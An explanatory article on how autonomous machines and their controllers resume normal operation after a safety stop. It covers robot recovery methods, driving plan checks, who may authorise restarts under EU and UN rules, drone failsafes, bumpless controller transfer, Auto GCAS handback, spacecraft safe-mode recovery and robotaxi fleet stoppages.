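They tested the method in simulation by shifting the gripper, moving an object or tipping one over. The policy alone completed 56.3% of the tasks. With the recovery method, it completed 74.0% if the software was told when the failure had happened, and 64.4% if it had to detect the failure itself. Picking a candidate image at random gave about 57%, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the right image. In one set of tasks, starting the recovery 40 steps late reduced success from 73.3% to 58.3%, the same as with no recovery method.

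The method succeeded in 55 of 90 trials on a real robot arm. Generating the initial series took about 190 seconds. The method requires a policy that works through images and already has the necessary skill, and it assumes that the objects are still visible and within reach.

Shin and colleagues also tried retraining the policy itself on the same recovery data. On one set of tasks, three training methods reduced its success rate after failures from 52.5% to between 25.0% and 48.3%. Its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 93.2% to between 66% and 79%. Retraining worked much better in Neural Simplex, perhaps because it used a small network, an accurate simulation of every step and a million of the original examples to keep learning stable. For a large policy with little recovery data, restarting from a different state or with a different goal seems safer than retraining.

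### Checking a fresh plan before normal driving resumes

*AutoAgent0* (2026), published in October, adds plan checks and recovery manoeuvres to an existing self-driving policy without retraining it. The software scores each path that the policy proposes:

score = C × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

C is 0 if the software predicts a collision and 1 otherwise. D is 1 if the path ends in a traffic or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road. P is 0 if the path comes too close to hitting a pedestrian. T, E and L rate the time to a possible collision, the progress along the route and the position in the lane, each from 0 to 1. A path passes with a score of at least 0.43. If two of T, E and L are 0, the score cannot exceed 0.417, so the path fails. A path whose only fault is a near miss with another vehicle can still score 0.583 and pass.

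If every proposed path fails, an AI model that can interpret camera images chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The software works out the details and applies the same check. If no version of the manoeuvre passes, the software gives the model the reason and the model chooses again. If a limited number of attempts all fail, the car brakes.

When the manoeuvre is complete, the software checks new proposals from the driving policy. Normal driving resumes only if one of them passes; otherwise the software searches for a manoeuvre again. The passing score is the same for leaving normal driving as for returning to it, so there is no hysteresis. However, each manoeuvre lasts one to six seconds by default, which limits how quickly the car can switch back and forth.

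*AutoAgent0* tested the method on 200 simulated routes, half of them with unusual hazards. The table shows how each addition affected SparseDriveV2, one of the three driving policies tested.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route | Recovery triggers per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | none |
| With plan checks, braking if all fail | 60.0% | 0.095 | not reported |
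| With better obstacle detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |

Braking prevented most collisions, but the car often got stuck or triggered the check again because the same policy still faced the same obstacle. The manoeuvres reduced these triggers by more than 60%. Collisions nearly tripled compared with braking, since a car that drives around an obstacle can hit something else, but there were still only about a third as many as with the policy alone. The other two policies also improved, from 32.0% to 69.0% and from 85.0% to 90.3%. In a second simulator, SparseDriveV2's success rate rose from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the ride became less smooth.

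Retries worked better when the model was told why its plan had failed and could not choose the same type of manoeuvre again. With both changes, 83.4% of routes succeeded, compared with 77.3% when the model could try up to three times without this feedback. A different manoeuvre is not enough if the model has misread the scene. On one blocked road, the small model Qwen3.5-9B switched from creeping forward to swerving left and back again. It had misjudged how the other vehicle was moving and which side was free, and the car collided and ran out of time. Claude Opus 5 also failed at first when it tried to pass on the right, but it then reversed to make room and got through.

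A stricter check makes the car safer but more likely to get stuck. On a sample of 34 routes, raising the passing score from 0.43 to 0.84 reduced collisions from 0.059 per route to zero, but the car ran out of time on 12 routes instead of 2.

The simulator pauses while the model chooses a manoeuvre. Opus 5 typically took 4.2 seconds, in which time a car on a real road travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would cover about 58 metres. The car would need a separate, faster safety controller to protect it while the model is working, and the software would have to recheck the chosen manoeuvre against the latest sensor readings.

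## Deciding who may authorise the restart

Once somebody has corrected the cause of the hazard, the machine still needs permission to restart. That permission can come from software that reads the sensors, from a person beside the machine, or from an operator watching a screen somewhere else. Any of them can approve an unsafe restart, but they tend to do so for different reasons, so the best choice depends on the hazard.

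### Four hazards in one welding cell

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) decided separately for each hazard who may authorise the restart of a welding cell at a British company, where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder share the work. The company already had a range finder and a light barrier, which trigger an emergency stop if someone approaches the welder or enters the workbench while the machines are active. Gleirscher and Calinescu designed a controller with a wider choice of responses and a separate rule for resuming after each hazard.

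| Hazard | Safety response | Normal operation resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | Robot stops but stays powered | The operator has left the bench |
| Operator enters the workbench while the robot is elsewhere | Robot limits its force if it brings a workpiece to the bench | The operator has left the bench |
| Operator enters the guarded area while the robot is moving or the welder is on | Welder switches off; robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance | The operator has left and acknowledged a notification |
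| Operator is close to the welding spot while the robot is working and the welder is on | Welder switches off; robot stops but stays powered | The operator has left and somebody has carried out a reset procedure |

The rules on who may authorise a restart become stricter as the situation becomes more dangerous and less routine. When an operator shares a bench with an autonomous system, reaching over the bench is part of the job. If the operator did this 240 times in an eight-hour shift and each manual reset took ten seconds, the resets would take up 40 minutes of the shift. The bench is also small, with few places where a sensor could miss somebody.

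The guarded area is larger, and the operator is not supposed to be in it while the machines are running. An acknowledgement shows that the operator knows the machines are about to speed up again, but not that the operator was alone in the area.

Somebody who has come close to a live welder may be hurt, or may have gone in to free a jammed part that is still jammed. A reset procedure lets a person check for both before work resumes. It also makes the restart less dependent on the range finder, which in this design detects both when someone approaches and when nobody is close any more. Gleirscher and Calinescu assumed that the range finder fails 5% of the times an operator enters the cell, and that 20% of undetected approaches to the welder lead to an accident. Under these assumptions, missed detections alone lead to an accident in 1% of entries. Both assumed rates are guesses, because the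 researchers had no data from the factory.

Gleirscher and Calinescu's example model for the welder hazard is more lenient than their table. In the model, the cell resumes as soon as nobody is close to the welder and the operator has left the guarded area. The notification then changes to "ok", the safety mode returns to normal, and the robot exchanges workpieces. The model has no step for the reset procedure. Software generated the controller from such a model and checked it, but this kind of check can pass without the reset unless someone has specified the reset as a property to verify.

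### Automatic resumption

An automatic restart avoids needless waiting, and the software applies the same test at the end of a night shift as at the beginning. Automatic restart requires sensors that cover the whole danger zone. If they miss somebody, the machine may restart with that person inside the zone. It can also startle someone nearby who thinks the stopped machine is switched off.

European law allows automatic restarts as an exception. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, generally allows a machine to start, or to restart after a stoppage "whatever the cause", only when somebody deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. A machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. According to a document published by the Northern Ireland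 Assembly, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive.

The exception leaves the manufacturer to show that the restart is safe, and other parts of the regulation limit how it can do so. The operator must be able to make sure from every control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal before it starts, and people must have time to get out or prevent the start. Protective devices such as light barriers must also keep moving parts from starting while the operator can reach them. In the welding cell, the automatic rule at the bench is therefore acceptable only if the sensors reliably detect an arm or a hand that is still over the bench.

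In a newer cell, a camera system with a neural network might judge whether the bench is empty. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 puts the main technical requirements for such systems into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying them under the EU's AI Act. A manufacturer that wants to use such a system for this will therefore have to justify it mainly under the machinery rules.

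### Reset by a person on the spot

The most familiar latched stop is the red emergency stop button, which stays engaged once pressed. The European Union's regulation requires the stop command to last until a person releases the button by an appropriate action. Releasing the button may only permit a restart, not trigger one. Restarting the machine therefore takes at least two deliberate acts, and releasing the button by mistake does not set the machine in motion.

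ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, separates a manual reset from a start command in the same way. The reset only makes the control system ready to accept a start. The standard also requires the reset button to be outside the danger zone, with a good view of it. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, lists the start interlock, the restart interlock and the reset among the changes. Gleirscher and Calinescu worked from the 2011 edition, so anyone copying their resumption rules should check them against the new text.

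A person at the machine can notice things that no sensor was installed to detect, such as a smell of burning, a bent gripper or a colleague's jacket hanging on the open gate. But sending someone to look takes time, which is short in a staffed factory and long on a remote site.

The reset loses most of its value if people press the button out of habit. Suppose the sensors miss a hidden person 5% of the time, and a worker who looks around before pressing the button misses that person 10% of the time. If the two errors are independent, both miss the person only 0.5% of the time. But if the worker presses the button without looking four times out of five, the worker misses the person 82% of the time, and both miss the person 4.1% of the time, which is hardly better than the sensors alone.

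Habit develops fastest where resets are frequent and almost always uneventful. This is another reason for the gradation in the welding cell. If the bench needed a manual reset 240 times a shift, the operator would probably treat the reset after an approach to the welder like all the others. Letting the software handle the routine cases makes the manual reset rare enough for people to take it seriously.

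A careful worker can also miss a person in danger who can't be seen from the reset button. One remedy is a second button in the hidden part of the cell. The worker has to walk in and press it, then press the outer button within a limited time, so nobody can complete the reset without entering the hidden area.

Another remedy gives the person inside control of the restart. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to have devices that cut them off from their energy supply, and these must be lockable wherever a worker cannot check that the supply is still off. If the worker behind the welder has padlocked the switch and carries the key, a colleague at the reset button cannot start the arm by mistake. Locking takes longer than pressing a button and protects only people who do it, so it suits repairs better than a quick step inside to pick up a dropped part.

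Large machines may have several control positions, and a worker at one could restart the machine while a worker at another still thinks it is stopped. The regulation therefore lets only one position control the machine at a time, except that stop controls work from every position.

### Release by a remote operator

Many autonomous machines work where nobody is close enough to press a button. A remote operator can assess a driverless forklift at the far end of a warehouse within seconds, and can look after many machines. But the owner has to pay for cameras, a dependable data link and enough staff to answer requests promptly. The main weakness is that the operator sees only what the machine transmits.

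The European Union's regulation allows the remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions must be available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly, and while the protective devices are working. The information on the screen must give a complete and accurate view of the operation. The machine must not be able to run if the supervisory function is switched off.

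These conditions do not allow anyone to restart the system on the assumption that the area is clear. If a forklift has stopped with its camera against a wall, the supervisor cannot see the working area, so somebody has to go and look. A frozen camera image is harder to notice, because an old image of an empty aisle looks the same as a current one. The system therefore needs to check that the images are current before it accepts a start command.

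The regulation also requires the machine to carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor orders it to move. The supervisor's release lets the forklift resume work but does not switch off the sensors that would stop it for a pedestrian. The sensors are needed because, with the video delay and their own reaction time, a supervisor could not prevent a collision with somebody who steps out just after the release.

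The Machinery Regulation does not cover road vehicles, and their remote staff can have too much influence or too little. The Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, but the Cruise car needed no one's permission to move off again.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the survey of dependable robots, warns that an operator with a takeover button offers little protection without the information, training and time to use it well. The survey recommends that a handover tell the operator the machine's state, the hazard it detected, what it was doing, what it can no longer do, which actions are available and how much time is left. For the stopped forklift, "Person last detected two metres ahead, now behind a shelf, no time limit" gives the operator a reason to wait, while "Obstacle detected, continue?" can lead to a hasty approval. The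 survey leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection, because people react too slowly to most collisions and losses of balance.

### Cars that must be switched off and on again

UN Regulation 157, published by the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while a human driver remains ready to take over. In the 2023 version, what happens after a stop also depends on why the car stopped.

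An emergency manoeuvre, such as braking hard behind a car that has cut in, is a response to an imminent collision. The system may end it only when the collision risk has disappeared or the driver has switched the system off. After that, the system continues to drive. If the car has stopped, the system may move off again and turn off the hazard lights by itself.

The rules are much stricter after a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop in the least dangerous place it can reach. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the manoeuvre begins no sooner than ten seconds after the request. A severe fault starts it immediately. Once the car has stopped, the automated system must switch itself off. The hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off, and the car may not move away without manual input. The driver can use the system again only after a new engine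 start/run cycle, which usually means turning the car off and on again.

The difference makes sense because the two stops suggest different causes. Hard braking behind another car suggests that the system is working and that the hazard was outside the car and has visibly gone. A minimal risk manoeuvre suggests that the driver was asleep, ill or absent, or that the car was faulty, and stopping the car does not fix any of these problems.

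The new engine cycle works like the reset of a latched stop, after which the system becomes active only if several conditions are met. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened and must activate the system deliberately. The car must have no fault that affects the system's safety, its self-check must succeed, its data recorder must be working, and the road and weather must be suitable. The system must also have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or moving the steering wheel.

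These checks would probably catch a driver who is still unconscious. They are less likely to catch one who fell asleep, woke up when the car stopped, and wants to get home. Because the rule requires a deliberate act but not a rest, such a driver can restart the engine, blink, touch the wheel and reactivate the system within a minute or so.

The wording is also changing, so a manufacturer should work from the latest version. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a supplement adopted in June 2025 on the terms for the system's status after an engine start/run cycle.

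A fully driverless car has no driver to turn the engine off and on. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first regulation for such cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must demonstrate in a safety case that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have audited safety management systems and keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). A manufacturer whose cars resume driving by themselves after a safety stop would presumably have to justify that choice in its safety case, and the reports from the road could later show whether the justification was right.

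The two regulations may overlap, because a lane-keeping system could also gain approval as one feature of a larger automated driving system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would remove such systems from Regulation 157. Regulation 157's engine-cycle rule would then no longer apply to them, and their restart would depend on the newer regulation.

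### When a lost radio link comes back

A drone that loses contact with its pilot usually has a failsafe, a preset response such as hovering, landing or flying home. When the signal returns, it shows only that the radio works again, not that the drone can safely continue its mission. By then the drone may have used the battery charge it needed for the rest of the route, or another aircraft may have moved into its path. The pilot may also have put the controls down with the sticks in a position that would send the drone somewhere unexpected.

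A link that has failed once may fail again soon, particularly if the mission takes the drone back behind the same hill. If the drone restarted its mission every time the signal returned, it could fly out of range, turn for home, regain contact and fly out again until its battery ran low, even though each switch was a correct response to the state of the link.

ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, avoids this on multicopters by leaving the drone in its failsafe mode when the radio signal returns. The pilot has to select another flight mode to take over or continue the mission. This is in effect a latched response with a remote reset. But ArduPilot's software for fixed-wing aircraft can return the aircraft to its earlier mode without the pilot after a brief dropout. PX4, another open-source autopilot, normally has the drone hold its position for a few seconds before most failsafe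 actions, so the operator can step in before it flies home or lands.

The Machinery Regulation largely excludes aircraft, but it contains a similar rule for machines on the ground. Losing or regaining power or a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation and, in particular, must not cause a machine to start unexpectedly. For example, a robot arm that loses power halfway through a movement should not finish it when the power returns, because a worker may have gone in to inspect the machine. A stop command given before the interruption must also remain in effect afterwards, so the controller cannot keep it only in temporary memory, where a short power cut could erase it.

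### Renewed permission and a limit on attempts

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires that the problem be resolved and the robot's authority renewed before it resumes. This rule fits most of these cases. Either condition can be met without the other. When the drone's radio link comes back, the original problem is resolved, but nobody has yet approved the rest of the mission. When a worker presses the reset button out of habit, the worker has given permission, but a colleague may still be behind the arm.

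The rule allows automatic restarts if the owner permits them in advance and only for certain hazards. In the welding cell, that standing permission would cover only the bench. The survey adds that automated recovery attempts need a limit, because repeated attempts can add up to wear, delay, unwanted contact and extra work for people. It does not specify the limit, which has to depend on the machine. The bench could resume by itself hundreds of times a day in normal use, but a gripper that has dropped the same glass twice should probably wait for a person.

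A limit on automatic restarts works best if further restarts need permission from someone with a better view of the situation. A forklift might restart by itself after the first two stops in an aisle, need the remote supervisor's approval after the third and wait for a technician after the fourth. If the supervisor could approve every further attempt from the same camera image, the limit would create extra work without providing any new information about the aisle.

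The survey also calls for a record of every transfer of authority, showing who or what was in control, when this changed, what information supported the change and whether the recipient took over. Without this, a remote supervisor may assume that a worker on the floor has checked the aisle, while the worker assumes that the supervisor has checked it on camera. The European Union's regulation already has a similar requirement for machines whose behaviour can evolve by itself. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. If such records include restarts, a factory can count how often each person or system gave permission and how soon the next stop followed. It can also identify workers who always reset the system within two seconds of the alarm and have probably stopped checking for hazards first.

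## Transferring control and restoring functions in stages

Even when a return is justified and authorised, the transfer can go wrong. The task controller's records may have gone out of date while the safety controller was in control. The task controller's first command can then differ sharply from the safety controller's last one, making a drone lurch or a robot arm jerk.

### Records that go out of date during a stop

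One such record is a running total of past errors. A drone's speed controller might command an acceleration of

a = 0.5e + 0.1S

where e is the target speed minus the actual speed, and S is the total of e over time. The part of the controller that keeps this total is called the integrator. It corrects errors that persist, such as those from a steady headwind.

Suppose the target is 5 metres per second and the safety controller holds the drone still for 20 seconds. If the task controller keeps running in the background, S grows by 5 every second and reaches 100. When the task controller regains control, it commands an acceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared. A drone that can manage only 3 accelerates at that limit and continues past the target speed, because S shrinks only while the drone is flying too fast. Engineers call this integrator wind-up.

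A simple remedy is to reset S to zero. Another is to freeze S during the stop, which preserves any correction for wind that the controller had worked out. Bumpless transfer instead sets S so that the incoming controller's first command equals the outgoing controller's last one. The hovering drone's last command was zero acceleration, so 0.5 × 5 + 0.1S must equal zero, and S must be −25. The table shows the effect of each choice if air resistance is ignored.

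| S at the return | First acceleration requested | Time to reach 5 m/s | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (left running) | 12.5 m/s² | 1.7 s | 18 m/s |
| 0 (reset) | 2.5 m/s² | 3.4 s | 5.9 m/s |
| −25 (bumpless) | 0 | 12.8 s | 5.1 m/s |

With wind-up, the drone would reach more than three times its target speed unless the decision module intervened again. In the log, this could look like the result of a return condition that was too lenient. The bumpless start is the smoothest but takes nearly four times as long as a reset to reach the target. It is also suitable only when the outgoing controller's last command is a sensible starting point for the task. If the safety controller is still braking at full force, a bumpless transfer carries that braking into the task, so the decision module should wait until it has ended.

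A smooth first command does not help if it follows an outdated plan. If the drone's route specifies a position for every second, the planned position will have moved 100 metres ahead during the 20-second stop, and the controller may cut a corner to catch up. The software should restart the route's clock at the drone's actual position or plan a new route from there. Maps can also be outdated. A robot arm may reach for a part that a worker has moved, so the software should discard anything it recorded before the stop and look again.

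Sometimes the target set before the hazard is still the right one. *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, by IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, describes an Airbus A380 autopilot mode that responds to a collision warning by itself and returns to the previously selected flight level after the message "Clear of Conflict". This is presumably acceptable because the avoidance manoeuvre is short and the assigned height normally still applies.

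A stop can also leave a step of the job half done. If a welding robot stops in the middle of a seam, starting the seam again could burn through the metal, while moving on to the next one would leave a weak joint. Designers can decide in advance which steps the machine may repeat, which it may continue and which it must leave to a person. The machine can safely retake a photograph, but a person should probably inspect a half-finished weld. The software should also check the workpiece, because the step counter may already have advanced to the next step when the arm stopped.

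### Switching, blending and filtering

Averaging the two controllers' commands would make the switch smoother, but it could steer the machine straight into an obstacle, as in the earlier example of the tree.

Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, use "blending" for something safer. Their method is for groups of robots under Black-Box Simplex, the design described earlier that keeps the last safe series of commands in reserve. Without blending, a single pair of robots on a collision course sends the whole group back to its stored commands. With blending, the module works as follows:

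1. It checks the new commands for the whole group.
2. If they fail, it picks one robot, such as one of the pair about to collide, and replaces that robot's new commands with its stored ones.
3. It checks the mixed plan, and replaces another robot's commands if the plan still fails.

In the worst case, every robot follows its stored commands, which have already passed the module's safety check. Blending therefore keeps the safety guarantee, but it requires extra checks.

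Sheikhi and colleagues tested this on robots that had one simulated minute to cross a circle. With 11 robots, 42% reached their targets without blending and 100% with it. With 13 robots, the figures were 0% and 94%, and with 16, 0% and 59%. Without blending, the stored commands pushed all the robots out of the circle, and the task controller then regained control for a few steps before the group had to retreat again. The successful crossing by 12 robots described earlier used no blending and may have been lucky, since only 8% of robots arrived in repeated runs with 12.

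Blending does not suit robots that must act together, such as two arms carrying one sheet of glass. Each robot also still switches abruptly between new and stored commands.

A safety filter makes the change gradual for a single machine. It passes on the task controller's command if that is safe, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that is. Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a vehicle heading straight for a wall, which can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. With distance d and speed v, the vehicle can still stop if 2d − v² is at least zero. With a simple setting, the filter limits the acceleration u to

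u ≤ −1 + (2d − v²) / (2v)

If the vehicle is moving at 1 metre per second and the task controller commands full acceleration, the filter allows it at 2.5 metres from the wall. At 1.5 metres the vehicle may only coast, and at 0.5 metres it has to brake fully. If it then turns towards open space, the acceleration limit rises again gradually, so normal operation does not resume at a single moment.

The filter starts to act earlier than a hard switch would, and Hobbs and colleagues found it slightly more conservative in their simulations. Its guarantee holds only if a safe command exists in every state that the filter allows, and they recommend a backup controller in case the calculation finds none. A filter does not prevent wind-up either. If the task controller keeps commanding more speed than the filter permits, S keeps growing, so the designer should feed the executed command back to the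 task controller.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite design with 14 safety constraints. A filter enforces most of them, but limits such as fuel use need a hard switch. The programme also found that learned controllers trained with a safety filter in place came to depend on it, unless the training penalised each intervention. A controller that depends on the filter might never fully regain control.

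| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hard switch | Safety, if the safety controller is sound and starts in time | The size of the jump at each switch |
| Averaging two commands | A gradual change | Safety, unless something checks the result |
| Blending by robot | Safety for the group, if the model is accurate | Abrupt changes for individual robots |
| Safety filter | Safety with the smallest change to each command, if a safe command always exists | Progress, since the filter may hold the machine at the limit indefinitely |

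### Handing back to a pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map to determine when to act, and its pull-up reaches about five times the force of gravity.

The system ends the recovery as soon as it determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain, without testing whether the pilot is awake. In *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of a flight in a 1998 test aircraft, the system disengaged and announced, "You got it!" once the flight path pointed above the terrain. On one run at a mountainside, the nose was 28 degrees above the horizon at that moment, and the speed had dropped from 465 to about 400 knots. A pilot who takes over in a steep climb has to manage the speed quickly. If the aircraft was too slow to climb properly, the system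 also called out "Power! Power!"

The system stays armed after handing back control, which reduces the risk of returning it to a pilot who may be unconscious. On the same flight, it pulled up again about one second after the first pull-up, when another peak came into view. The pilot saved in 2016 woke after the recovery had begun and also pulled up, according to the Air Force Reserve Command. A pilot who stayed unconscious would depend on further recoveries, but the system does not activate if the aircraft is flying too slowly.

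People outside the cockpit may not know whether the pilot or the automation is flying. After one save, an instructor told Air Combat Command that it was unclear at first whether the student or Auto GCAS had righted the aircraft. The instructor found out only from the cockpit recording after the flight.

For small civilian aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, list three ways to end a recovery:

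- The autopilot stays on in an ordinary mode until the pilot switches it off.
- The autopilot switches off and the pilot takes over.
- The autopilot goes back to being on or off, as it was before the recovery.

The first option looks best for a pilot who has passed out, because the aircraft stays under automatic control. The third restores the pilot's earlier setting, but if the autopilot was off, it returns control to an unconscious pilot. Whichever option the manufacturer chooses, LeClair and colleagues recommend visual and audible signals of the autopilot's status when the manoeuvre ends. The visual warning should stay on while the terrain is a threat, even if the pilot has disconnected the system.

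The military system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of each. Under "do no harm", the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, and the system must not start one if a component it relies on has failed. Once the failure has cleared, the system must leave its failed state, so the safety function has its own condition for returning to operation. Under "do not interfere", the system must stay inactive during landings and tell the pilot when a recovery starts and ends. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system does nothing if it cannot confirm that it is helping.

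Preventing collisions is the system's lowest priority because pilots can turn the system off. During development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Researchers therefore measured how late pilots would pull up, and set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The same priorities favour returning control quickly. Keeping control for another ten seconds might give an unconscious pilot time to wake, but it would also keep control from an alert pilot who was flying low on purpose.

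An aircraft can also lose height if the pilot interrupts a recovery. The 1998 team found that steering the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet. They therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw controls during a recovery, but let the pilot pull up harder, or use a switch on the stick to cancel the manoeuvre and regain full control.

The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The counts may differ because the pages were written at different times. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at the laboratory, says the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 versions that carry it. These counts are strong evidence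 for the intervention but weaker evidence about the handover, because they do not show how often a pilot needed a second recovery soon after the first. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the system is still being expanded and upgraded.

### Bringing a spacecraft out of safe mode

A spacecraft that detects a serious fault usually enters safe mode, in which it switches off everything it does not need to survive. The radio receiver, temperature control and attitude control (which keeps the craft pointing the right way) stay on. A tumbling craft has to steady itself first, because it could overheat, freeze, or turn its solar panels away from the Sun and run out of power. It then waits for instructions, normally using an antenna that works in almost any direction.

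Engineers restore the other functions in an order that follows from what each one needs:

1. Confirm that the craft is stable, warm enough and generating power.
2. Establish a dependable radio link, and then a faster one.
3. Download the fault records and work out what happened.
4. Restore the normal computer and pointing modes.
5. Switch on the instruments, ideally one at a time, and then resume the observing schedule.

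Between stages, operators check that temperatures, power and pointing are as expected and that the original fault has not returned. They switch on instruments one at a time rather than several at once, so that if the fault returns, the last instrument switched on is the likely cause and they can easily go back to the last stage that worked.

The delay caused by this caution matters more when time is short. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Controllers lost contact for about 80 minutes, until the probe resumed communication on its backup computer. A message and its reply took about nine hours in total, so at most eight exchanges in sequence could fit into the three days before the probe resumed its science work on 7 July. The team traced the problem to a timing conflict in a set of commands that it did not need to repeat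 before the flyby, so it could return to the original plan without redesigning anything.

NASA and the European Space Agency nearly lost their Sun-observing satellite SOHO in June 1998 because controllers skipped a check. A badly configured gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation, had triggered an emergency mode. The recovery software relied on a second gyroscope, which controllers had earlier switched off to save wear. The software used its output anyway, so the thrusters fired to cancel a rotation that did not exist and set the satellite spinning. The first gyroscope, which now worked properly, measured the spin. Controllers saw that the two disagreed, decided the working one was faulty and turned it off. They lost contact soon afterwards, and normal operations did not resume for about four months. The agencies' investigation board found that controllers could have prevented the loss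 by checking, at any time in more than five hours, whether the second gyroscope was running.

The Hubble Space Telescope shows how a restart can appear to work and then fail. By late 2023, three of its six gyroscopes still worked, and one of them had begun to give false readings. The telescope entered safe mode five times in just over six months.

| Entered safe mode | Resumed science | Configuration after the restart |
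|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2023 | 20 November | Three gyroscopes |
| 21 November 2023 | By 23 November | Three gyroscopes |
| 23 November 2023 | 8 December | Three gyroscopes, in a higher-precision mode |
| 23 April 2024 | 29 April | Three gyroscopes |
| 24 May 2024 | 14 June | One gyroscope, with another in reserve |

After the third stop, NASA tested the gyroscopes for about two weeks and then restored the telescope in stages, its two main cameras first and two other instruments later. The telescope ran for four and a half months before stopping again, so even a month of monitoring would not have revealed the fault. After the next restart, it ran for 25 days. Engineers could get normal readings by resetting the faulty gyroscope's electronics, but the false readings always returned.

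In June 2024 NASA stopped trying to restore Hubble's old configuration and began pointing the telescope with one gyroscope. Engineers had developed this method years earlier, using other sensors to supply the missing information. The telescope took longer to lock onto its targets, could not follow objects closer than Mars and lost about 12% of its observing time. But it no longer depended on the faulty gyroscope that kept stopping it, and it had a working one in reserve.

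## Bringing a fleet of driverless cars back into service

Hubble's engineers could spend weeks restoring one telescope, but a robotaxi company may have to restart hundreds of cars in one evening on streets that other people need. Those cars would all be running the same software and would all have stopped for the same reason.

### When many cars stop at once

A driverless taxi may stop and send a request to a remote assistant when its software can't determine whether to proceed. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 50 assistants, each car sends a request about every 100 minutes, and each request takes two minutes to handle. On an ordinary day, about 20 cars are getting help at any moment. If the requests are independent, the 50 assistants will almost never all be busy.

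A power cut or a flood makes many cars request help at the same time. If all 1,000 cars do so at once and the assistants answer 25 requests a minute, the last car waits 40 minutes, provided that no new requests arrive. But a car that gets past one dark traffic light soon reaches another. If each car needs help again after 20 minutes of driving, the queue never clears. It settles at about 500 cars, because the 500 cars still moving send 25 new requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer.

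Fairly small changes can prevent this. If the cars drove for 40 minutes between requests, the assistants could just keep up, and only 50 or 60 cars would be stopped at any moment. Taking half the cars off the road early would also work. Doubling the number of assistants would too, but a company can't hire and train 50 people during a power cut.

The order in which assistants answer requests also matters, because stopped cars block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of a mass stoppage in San Francisco. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may release a car that can't move because the one in front of it is still waiting. Smith has seen inadequate systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests.

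Letting cars clear the road without asking would shorten the queue, but the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was doing exactly that.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

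Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant and waited for the answer before crossing. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

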